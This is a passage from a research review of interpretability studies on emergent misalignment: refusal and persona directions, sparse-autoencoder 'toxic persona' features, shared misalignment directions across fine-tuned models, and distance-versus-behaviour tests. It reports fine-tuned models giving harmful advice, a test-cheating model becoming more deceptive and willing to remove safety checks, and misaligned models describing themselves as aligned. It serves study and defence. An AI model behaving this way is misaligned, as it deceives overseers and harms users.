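With a refusal reading of 4 and a compliance reading of 1, the strength is 3. If the compliance reading rises to 5, the strength falls to 0, but the refusal reading is still 4. Someone who monitored only the refusal direction would wrongly expect the model to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues use "representational independence" for a requirement stricter than two directions being at right angles. The reverse can also happen, because two vectors may be similar in a part that later layers ignore.

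Zhong and Li's interventions suggest that something like this happens in real models. Adding the compliant direction took Llama from refusing nearly all harmful requests to refusing almost none, and cut Qwen's refusals by about half. Both models still answered harmless questions coherently. With the direction added, though, more than half of Llama's replies to harmful requests were neither refusals nor harmful answers. They were typically incoherent or off topic, so the fall in refusals doesn't show how much more often the model gave useful help.

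Strengthening the refusal direction after the point of the intervention partly restored refusals, but strengthening it before that point did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, and that the persona blocks the step where this would affect the reply.

Removing the added persona component restored most refusals, while removing a random direction did not. Refusals in Llama recovered most fully when the team removed the component at the same layer where it had added the vector, but this largely undoes the intervention, so the result is less informative than it looks. Removing it at an earlier layer failed, as expected, because the vector wasn't there yet. The better evidence is that removing it two layers after the addition still restored refusal to 86% in Llama and to slightly above its normal rate in Qwen. These results concern a vector that the experimenters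 added, and a compliant character that arises from ordinary conversation may affect refusal differently.

Trait vectors interact too. Zeng and colleagues added every pair of 19 general personality vectors to Qwen3-8B. In 64 of the 171 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points compared with adding its vector alone, and in 40 both lost that much. All 40 were pairs of steerable traits. They added both vectors at full strength, so some of the losses may come from pushing the activations too far overall, regardless of which traits were combined.

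Researchers usually take the reading at the last prompt token, but a refusal can also begin later. The gpt-oss-20b model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Zeng and colleagues applied the "evil" vector from the related model to it, it still refused in some cases. Those refusals began in the reasoning, where the model wrote that it was heading towards harmful content and then moved away from it.

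## Features of misaligned characters found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features without anyone choosing traits first, so it can reveal changes that measurements along trait directions miss. By comparing how active each feature is before and after fine-tuning, researchers have found features that can induce or suppress broad misalignment in GPT-4o and several open models. If one uses these changes to measure how far a model has moved towards another character, the result depends heavily on the choice of dictionary and the weight given to each feature.

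### How the dictionary works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation h in three steps:

1. It computes one number for every feature in the dictionary. This is the encoding.
2. It keeps the k largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero.
3. It decodes the result by multiplying each remaining number z by its feature's direction d and adding everything to a fixed vector b:

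ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The output ĥ is an approximation of the original activation. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The squared term is the approximation error, and the λ term penalizes the use of many features at once. Designs that enforce a limit in step 2 can set λ to zero, while older designs skip that step and rely on the penalty.

The features come without names. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active, often with help from another language model, so the label is a guess based on a sample of texts.

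Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at each token. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then applied it to chat versions of the model. A dictionary trained this way can show that fine-tuning has strengthened an existing feature, but it has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning created.

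### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers in nine areas: programming and eight kinds of advice, including health, law and personal finance. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts, which Betley and colleagues had written to bring out misaligned answers. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens outside the system prompt and computed

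change = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

They ranked the features by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models. A large increase doesn't show what a feature does, so they added each of the top 1,000 to GPT-4o's activations and scored the answers. For the 40 with the strongest effect, they looked for the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The final list contains the ten features that produced the most misalignment at that strength. The strongest of these was tenth in the original ranking, and none of the nine features above it made the list.

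### The toxic persona feature

In pretraining text, feature 10 was most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about the mansions they had fired on. In chats, it was most active on offensive passages and jailbreaks, especially persona-based jailbreaks. It distinguished persona-based jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93.

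Adding the feature to GPT-4o's activations made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features on the list involve sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice and one for sarcastic remarks in fiction.

Among the advice and code models compared, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For the most relevant features, activations on a single prompt were enough to tell the two groups apart. The perfect separation is less impressive because the team had found the toxic persona feature by comparing some of these same models.

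A further experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthens the feature. Adding the feature to the original model made the answers in every bad-advice dataset more likely and those in almost every good-advice dataset less likely. Training on bad advice therefore favors activating the feature. The persona selection model would predict this if the feature represents a character who gives such advice.

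### Changes that the answers don't show

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on code that cheats on its tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment questions too, but in other tests it was more deceptive than a control model and more willing to remove safety checks. So the feature's increased activity may reflect a real problem that the main questions didn't detect.

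Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, looked for such features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after training on bad medical advice. They found features for jailbreak personas, manipulation and fictional villains. In Llama, these features also rose surprisingly strongly after training on good medical advice, though less than after training on bad advice. Before treating a rise in one of these features as an early warning, a developer would need to know how much it usually rises after harmless training.

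Wang and colleagues could undo the misalignment with very little data. They took a model trained on insecure code and ran 35 more training steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But health advice didn't fully restore the model, even though its answers to the standard questions were almost back to normal. The toxic persona feature fell without returning to its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

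### Features that fall

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the GPT-4o work, examines the 1,000 features that weakened most. Many of the features that could repair the misaligned models were related to explaining things, answering questions or giving sensible advice.

The feature whose activation fell most is strongly active on the marker that opens each assistant message and on web pages with practical instructions. Strengthening it brought both the misalignment and incoherence scores of all the misaligned models below 1%. But many of the features that were best at repairing misaligned models did little to make the original model misaligned when suppressed. OpenAI therefore describes these features as protective and the toxic persona feature as a driver of misalignment.

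Open models change in a similar way. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained one copy of each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and another on good advice in the same field:

change = mean activation after bad advice − mean activation after good advice

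This comparison removes changes that come from the subject or from fine-tuning in general, which matters given what Arditi and Chen found. Only 7–27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, while those for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

However, most of the 200 features that changed most in each direction had no apparent connection with alignment and were related to things like the structure of the conversation or particular tokens. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 features across the four models, mainly by their labels, and found that 25 could induce misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most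 35% after fine-tuning. Yet it ranked only between 87th and 120th by size of change.

The size of the change didn't predict how well a feature worked for steering in any of the models. In three of them, the team also tested 50 random features from the 200 that had risen most, and these almost never induced misalignment. Choosing features by label worked better, although most of those features didn't induce misalignment either.

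### From features to a distance

One can describe a fine-tuned model by a profile, the list of changes in all its features, and then compute the distance between two profiles. Suppose P, Q and R are three fine-tuned copies of the same model, and only four features changed:

| Change in feature | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain's speech | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sarcasm | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Assistant's identity | −2 | −2 | −2 |
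| Lists and headings | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If each feature has a weight w, the distance between P and Q is

d(P, Q) = √(w₁(p₁ − q₁)² + w₂(p₂ − q₂)² + …)

With equal weights, Q is 3 from P, and R is √(1² + 4²) = 4.12 away. A few reasonable changes to the method give different answers:

| Method | P to Q | P to R | Nearer to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3 | 4.12 | Q |
| Leave out lists and headings | 3 | 1 | R |
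| Split lists and headings into four features | 3 | 2.24 | R |
| Count only villain's speech | 0 | 1 | Q |
| Count only sarcasm | 3 | 0 | R |

Leaving out formatting features seems sensible when comparing characters, since much of the distance may otherwise come from features unrelated to character. But it requires trusting the features' labels. Arditi and Chen's label for one Llama feature describes content about abusive relationships, from educational discussions to explicit depictions of harm. Both an assistant that warns users about manipulation and one that manipulates them could activate it. Even a well-studied feature can have more than one name. In a summary of the GPT-4o work, OpenAI calls the toxic persona feature a "misaligned persona" feature.

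The measured distance between characters depends heavily on the dictionary. One dictionary might have a single feature for formatting, while another has separate ones for bullets, numbers, headings and tables. If each of these four rises by 1 instead of the single feature rising by 4, they add 4 to the squared distance instead of 16. R is then nearer to P than Q is, even though the model hasn't changed.

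Real dictionaries differ a great deal, even when researchers build them in the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both encoding and decoding. For dictionaries of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so one can't dismiss them as noise. Larger dictionaries had less in common than smaller ones, and those that kept a fixed number of features active varied more than those trained with a sparsity penalty. OpenAI's much larger dictionary also keeps a fixed number active, but this doesn't undermine its steering results, since a feature can steer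 the model whether or not another dictionary contains it.

Distances might be more stable if researchers compared groups of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features which rarely reappear in a second dictionary still tend to lie in subspaces that do reappear. A related remedy is to multiply each difference between two profiles by its feature's direction, add the results and measure the length of the sum. If the four formatting features point in almost the same direction, their changes add up to about 4 again, and the distance between P and R returns to 4.12. However, this is essentially the Euclidean distance between the reconstructed activations, so it has the same weaknesses.

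### Which features should count most

One could weight each feature by its influence on behaviour, but the distance would depend on the behaviour chosen. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature, GPT-4o recommended more illegal actions but made no more factual errors. A feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. In the invented example, Q is nearer to P if features are weighted by their effect on illegal advice, and R is nearer if they are weighted by their effect on accuracy.

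The training dataset also affects which features strengthen. Training on obviously bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, while training on subtly bad advice strengthened one for understatement. Consistent with this, the models trained on obviously bad advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, though this comparison used only one training run per dataset. A distance measure that gives more weight to sarcasm features could therefore understate the change in a model trained on subtly bad advice.

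Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate a feature's influence without having to steer with all two million of them. They measure how much removing a feature's unusual activity would reduce the probability of a particular answer:

influence ≈ −(g · d)((h − h̄) · d)

In this formula, h is the activation at a token of the prompt, h̄ is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activation. The result is large and positive if the feature is unusually active and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. The final value is the average of this result over the prompt's tokens, minus the same average for an acceptable answer to the same prompt.

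The 100 features with the most influence included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 whose activation changed most. The same method worked for a model that validated users' beliefs too readily, and the same feature ranked first in both cases. It is most active on heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". Weighting profiles by influence could therefore place a malicious character close to one that flatters its users. Telling the two apart would require giving more weight to features that differ between them, even if those have less influence overall.

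Fixed weights also can't represent the protective features well, because a feature's importance depends on the model's starting point. Restoring the assistant feature has a large effect on a misaligned model, but removing protective features from the original model often has little effect.

### Movement towards a type of text

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the misalignment features, to learn what kind of text the features come from. The models' pretraining data aren't public, so the search can suggest what kind of text formed the features but can't identify the documents that did. The matches included stories about villains, accounts of domination or abuse, and sarcastic writing on many subjects. They came mostly from opinion posts, blogs and fan pages about fictional characters.

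The team then fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents, using the same generic user prompt for all of them. The intended feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases, but the outputs often resembled web pages instead of answers. For three features, the team also had a language model clean up the documents and paired them with suitable user prompts. With these changes, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

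New question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, worked better. After training on them, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and just under 10% were incoherent. Pairs based on random documents led to only 4% misaligned answers with the same settings, so the subject matter contributed to the effect. Across four comparisons, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times higher with the selected documents, although each result came from a single training run. It is unclear whether the generated pairs worked because of their format or because a language model wrote them.

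Vetter and colleagues suggest that such pairs may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this view, training on stories about villains can strengthen a villain feature because the model becomes more likely to write that kind of text. The feature may rise by the same amount if the assistant adopts a villain's aims when answering ordinary questions, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart from its average activation. If the assistant features fell at the same time, that would be better evidence that the assistant itself had changed. But they might also fall if the model had started writing web pages, so researchers still need to examine its answers.

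The ten Llama features that Arditi and Chen highlighted account for only a small part of how fine-tuning changed the model's activations. Their cosine similarities with the overall change ranged from 0.079 to 0.134. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would together account for about 11% of the change's squared length. Setting ten such features to zero in each model significantly reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

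A model can give harmful answers even when its toxic persona feature is not very active. Wang and colleagues saw this in some GPT-4o models that they fine-tuned on answers and code written by people. These models became incoherent and mildly misaligned after only five to ten training steps, even when the data were harmless. The team suspects that this behavior has a different cause from emergent misalignment.

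## Whether separately trained misaligned models share one character

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or insecure code can make a chat model broadly misaligned. Models trained separately on such data often change in partly similar ways, but they can differ in which harmful things they do and in whether they describe themselves as aligned or misaligned. The degree of similarity matters because, if the models all shared one character, a developer could learn its direction from one of them and use it to recognise or suppress the character in the others.

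### Similar directions from different data

The main evidence for a single character comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Anna Soligo and colleagues. They computed a direction for each misaligned model from its own answers:

misalignment direction = mean activation over misaligned answers − mean activation over aligned answers

The directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which re-examines the result. Soligo's team was also able to use such directions to suppress misaligned behaviour across models, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026).

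Two models' directions can differ substantially even when their cosine is 0.8. Suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a part they share and a part of its own, with all three parts at right angles to one another. The cosine is then the squared length of the shared part. At 0.8, the shared part has a length of √0.8 ≈ 0.89, and each model's own part has a length of √0.2 ≈ 0.45, about half as much. A difference of that size could easily include whatever distinguishes a sadistic character from a dishonest one.

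The directions could also be similar because harmful answers are similar, whichever model writes them. If two models both produce insults, the difference between insulting and polite text may dominate both directions. To check this, one could run the original model on the same answers and compute a direction from its activations. If that direction were just as similar to the other two, the high cosines would be weak evidence about what fine-tuning had changed.

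Haseeb and Tahir also looked for shared mechanisms. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own contribution to the residual stream. They copied one head's contribution at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation along the misalignment direction. Out of 368 heads, the same three ranked in the top five for all three models. If each model's top five were picked at random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be below 0.001.

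They then did the reverse, replacing the contributions of each misaligned model's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates come from only nine questions, but in every model the top five heads had a larger effect than any of ten random sets of heads. The heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Moving the contributions of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another recovered 59–119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

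This is good evidence that the three models depend on some of the same components, but weaker evidence that they have the same character, since several characters could use the same heads. All three models also started from the same weights, and the sample answers that defined their directions all came from the medical model. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, a later paper from Soligo's group argues that training leads to broad misalignment because it is an easier solution for the optimizer than narrow misalignment. Copies of one model might then converge because the same solution is easy for all of them.

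### Data in a different format

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with less similar datasets. One trains a model to have unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes are harmless in themselves, but training on them can still cause misalignment. The researchers also rewrote the medical advice and the unpopular tastes as programming tasks with the same content.

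| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

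In Qwen, the direction from bad medical advice was closer to the one from recorder solos than to the one from the same medical advice written as code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all bad data strengthen a single malicious character. It resembles the earlier finding that "evil" vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories differ considerably, although in that case the format varied in the prompts rather than in the training data.

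Some of the disagreement may come from the measurement. Models trained on code may answer ordinary questions partly in code, so their misaligned and aligned answers could differ in format as well as harmfulness. The code versions of the data also caused less misalignment than the conversational versions, which leaves fewer misaligned answers from which to compute a direction.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested whether a direction from one model would work in another. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions were nearly perpendicular on average, so the increase doesn't mean that one character is the opposite of the other. Removing the second direction may have damaged something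 that was limiting the model's misaligned answers. The comparison lacks a useful control, the removal of a random direction. Still, a developer who removed the insecure-code direction because they assumed it was universal would have made this model worse.

The kind of task in the training data may matter more than the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks. For example, models trained on bad tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring questions in many subjects than models trained on bad critiques were. The medical, financial and sports datasets that Edward Turner and colleagues released in 2025 differ in subject, but all consist of advice. Much of the evidence for convergence comes from these datasets, so it may mainly show that models trained on bad advice resemble each other.

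### A subspace found before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already has, researchers should be able to find that character beforehand and prevent misalignment by blocking it. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the reckless-versus-cautious character subspace described earlier. That subspace comes from the model before any fine-tuning and lies mostly outside the subspace for writing style.

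Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the part of each activation that lay in the character subspace. None of the fine-tuned model's answers to broader questions were misaligned, compared with 27.7% after fine-tuning without the removal. Removing a random subspace with the same number of directions, at the same layers, left the rate at 27.5%.

The random control shows that removing just any few directions would not have worked. But the character subspace may carry much more of the model's ordinary activity than a random one, so removing it could be more disruptive. Nadaf didn't run a control matched for this. The subspace also has a cosine of 0.565 with the Assistant Axis, so removing it might have worked by changing the Assistant in general. Nadaf tested this by making the subspace perpendicular to the axis before removing it, and the misalignment rate was still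 0.0%.

When Nadaf added the character to the original model at increasing strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, higher than in the fine-tuned model, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. Adding the character that the original model associates with reckless writing can therefore make it broadly misaligned without any training on bad data.

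A further experiment applied the same idea to the gradient, which determines how each weight changes during training. Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would let certain weight matrices write along the character subspace, but the misalignment rate hardly changed (26.6%, against 26.7% with the full gradient). Fine-tuning can evidently change activations in the subspace through other weight changes, so a shared direction in activations doesn't imply a shared direction in the weight updates. However, the two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they don't exactly compare the same operation on activations and on weight updates.

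The subspace also doesn't account for everything a misaligned model does. When Nadaf removed it from a model that had already become misaligned, the misalignment fell by only 36%. Either the trained character also affects the answers in other ways, or removing the subspace is less effective once the model is misaligned.

The most serious limitation is that removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, rather than preventing bad advice from spreading beyond the training domain. We can't use this score to tell which happened, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

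The work also has a single author and covers one model. Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code didn't reproduce the usual contrast between insecure code and its educational version. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. The experiments on harmful advice may therefore not explain the original insecure-code result.

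### How much change do harmless fine-tunes share?

Nadaf also compared three misaligned models that Turner and colleagues had published, one for each of the advice datasets. The models were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction called an adapter. After subtracting a component common to all three, Nadaf found that the shifts in their activations had a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Random adapters are untrained, though, so this comparison doesn't establish how similar the shifts would be in three models trained on harmless advice.

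Harmful and harmless fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in similar directions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on either insecure or secure code, using LoRA in one run and updating all the weights in another. All four shifts in activations had cosines of about 0.75 to 0.80 with the direction from the chat model to the base model. Two shifts that each had a cosine of 0.78 with that direction, but were otherwise unrelated, would have a cosine of about 0.61 (0.78²) with each other. The training prompts omitted the usual chat markers, which may have pushed the models towards the base version.

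The misalignment direction accounted for far less of the change. With LoRA, the shift from insecure code had a cosine of 0.11 with this direction, while the shift from secure code had a cosine of about zero. The direction therefore distinguished harmful from harmless training, but it accounted for only about 1% (0.11²) of the insecure-code shift's squared length. Nadaf's subtraction of a common component should remove some of the general effect of fine-tuning from the figure of 0.90, but measuring how much remains would require a comparison with harmless fine-tunes.

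Even the same data don't always move a model in the same direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code by updating all its weights, it moved slightly away from misalignment, and only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% with LoRA. Training on bad medical advice led to about 22% misaligned answers even when they updated all the weights.

The misalignment directions in the base and chat versions were only partly the same. The ordinary cosine similarity between them was about 0.80, but rescaling the space by its covariance reduced it to 0.31. That rescaling tends to push vectors towards right angles, so 0.31 may understate the similarity. Transplanting a direction between models gives better evidence that the two versions share something. Adding a direction from one model to another that shared only its pretraining produced 2.83% misaligned answers,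 compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect was small, but it is difficult to explain if the directions had nothing in common.

### Misaligned models that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models identify themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets, then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

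| Fine-tuned on | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The team calls the models in the first row coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. A second test split the models similarly. Each model saw one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and chose the one it would be more likely to write. The financial model chose its own harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its own harmless ones 97% of the time. The same two groups appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply divided.

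"Inverted" is a slightly strong name, because fine-tuning did change how these models rated themselves. They scored 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), while the original model scored 0.04. The harmful-answer rates in the table also count a question as harmful if any of its ten answers was harmful. All six models had lower rates when they answered each question only once, so none of them consistently behaved like a villain.

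The self-descriptions are hard to explain if there is only one misaligned character. Perhaps the coherent models play an openly malicious character, while the inverted ones play someone who gives harmful advice but believes it is good. Or the inverted models might play a liar, who would deny resembling a misaligned system. A model might also play different characters in different contexts, with its answers about itself still coming mostly from the original Assistant. The persona selection model allows for this, since it treats training as changing a distribution over characters. These tests can't distinguish between the explanations, because a liar and a sincere but harmful adviser could choose the same description.

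The similarity between the models' harmful-behaviour directions doesn't separate the models that describe themselves as misaligned from those that describe themselves as aligned. Weckauff and colleagues computed each model's direction by subtracting its mean activation over harmless answers from its mean over harmful ones. Within the coherent group, the cosine similarities were 0.65 to 0.81. But the bad-medical model, which describes itself as misaligned, had similarities in the same range, 0.70 to 0.72, with the legal and security models, which describe themselves as aligned.

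A second direction, for self-assessment, was nearly perpendicular to the harmful-behaviour direction in every model. The team suggests that a model may represent the two separately, which would allow it to act harmfully without describing itself as misaligned. However, the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the coherent models, so this separation can't explain why the two groups differ. The self-assessment answers were often just labels or ratings, and some of the separation could come from comparing such short answers with ordinary replies. The self-assessment directions differed greatly between some models, with a cosine of 0.89 between the legal and security models but 0.13 between the financial and insecure-code models.

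Models can also differ in the kinds of harm they do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 104 fine-tuned models, made from eight open models and 13 datasets, for eight behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to increase:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

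A rise in deception from 60% to 70% is then a change of 0.25. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original insecure-code work, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Some of these differences may come from the original models rather than the training data. Highly misaligned models behaved more alike. This could be because strong misalignment converges on one character, but Domingues and colleagues point out that models with high rates also have less room to differ.

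A high cosine between two models' misalignment directions is therefore evidence that the models share a component of change, but it doesn't establish that they have the same character. Suppressing the shared component might still reduce harmful answers in both the medical and the legal model. But a developer who had inferred from the medical model that misaligned models admit to being misaligned would wrongly conclude that the legal model was safe.

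## Testing distance against similarity of behaviour

Two misaligned models can have similar directions and still behave differently, so researchers need to check a distance between activations against what the characters do. In one large test, the best distance measure was right 68% of the time about which of two characters behaved more like a third, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experimenters had chosen fairly clear-cut cases, so 68% indicates a weak relation between distance and behaviour in that test.

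Some researchers assume that distance reflects difference in behaviour without testing it. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), for example, uses the distance between persona embeddings as a proxy for how differently the personas behave. The distances shrink as the descriptions become richer, and the paper suggests that rich descriptions can reduce the variety of behaviour. This inference depends on smaller distances meaning more similar behaviour.

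Someone could test the relation in seven steps:

1. Choose about 50 characters and write several prompts for each.
2. Build each character's vector from its answers to one set of questions.
3. Put every character through a different set of situations and score how differently each pair behaves.
4. Repeat both measurements with fresh prompts and questions to find out how noisy they are.
5. Correlate the activation distances with the behavioural distances across all pairs.
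6. Shuffle the characters' names to see what correlations chance produces.
7. Check whether the written descriptions of the characters predict behaviour just as well.

### Comparing two tables of distances

A character's vector might contain 4,096 numbers and its record of behaviour 150 answers, and the numbers don't correspond to the answers. But one can compute the distance between each pair of characters from either kind of data, then correlate the two sets of distances.

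Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. In the method described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), the experimenter records a pattern of brain activity for each stimulus, computes the distance between every two patterns, and compares the resulting table with one from a computational model, another species or behaviour. A review, *Representational maps in the brain*, describes an influential early use in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared brain scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys, taken while both looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. Nobody could match a point in the human scan to a particular monkey neuron, but the distances between pictures were comparable.

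The closest precedent in language models concerns words rather than characters. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight chat models on 5,000 common nouns. In one task, a model chose the two words most related to a given noun from a list of 16. In the other, it wrote any five words the noun brought to mind. The team treated two nouns as similar if a model responded to them similarly, then compared these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' activations.

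| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Choices from a list | 0.43 |
| FastText, a ready-made table of word vectors | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |

Choices matched the activations much better than free responses did, probably because every noun was compared with the same set of words, while free responses to two nouns rarely overlap. Ready-made word vectors also did slightly better than the model's own free associations, so a modest correlation between behaviour and activations may be no higher than word vectors would give without running the model.

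Two tables can also agree because of a shared error. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, showed that a common way of estimating activity patterns from brain scans adds false structure to the similarity table. A similar problem could arise with characters if activations and behaviour came from the same answers. If the bard happened to talk about the sea in several replies, its activations and its text would both move away from the other characters', and the tables would agree because of that coincidence. Using different questions for the two measurements largely prevents this.

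### Choosing characters and situations

The choice of characters can make a poor measure look good. If all the harmful characters are theatrical and all the harmless ones are plain, a distance that depends only on theatricality will seem to predict harm. A better set would include a reviewer and a saboteur who both write in dry prose, and another reviewer and saboteur who both write in verse. The researcher can then see whether distance depends on writing style or behaviour.

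The situations have to bring out differences between the characters, and which ones do so depends on the model. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave models 1,144 characters described by 26 attributes, such as age, country and political views. The characters answered a personality questionnaire with 44 items and judged 131 moral scenarios, both on a five-point scale. To measure how much of the scale the characters used on an item, the team computed

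effective number of answers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₅²)

where p₁ to p₅ are the shares of characters choosing each answer. The result is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if all the answers are equally common.

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, averaged 1.36 on the personality items and 4.27 on the moral ones. On the questionnaire, 83.7% of its answers were a neutral 3. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, averaging 2.98 on personality and 1.20 on morality. All its characters gave the same answer to 17 of the moral scenarios. Most of Qwen's characters would therefore look nearly identical if compared only on moral judgements, however far apart their activations were.

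A wide spread of answers isn't enough for this test. The characters' assigned political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements in any of the models. Other attributes may explain some of the rest, but some may be random, and random differences can't correlate with distance. One reason to measure behaviour twice is to estimate how much of the variation is random.

### Scoring behaviour from choices and text

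A behavioural distance can combine what the characters choose with what they write:

behavioural distance = w × (share of choices that differ) + (1 − w) × (distance between texts)

The distance between texts usually comes from a separate, small language model that turns each answer into a vector. That vector reflects tone as well as content, so which characters count as similar can depend on the weight w. For example, the reviewer and the saboteur might make different choices in two of ten situations but have texts only 0.1 apart, while the reviewer and the bard make the same choices but have texts 0.6 apart.

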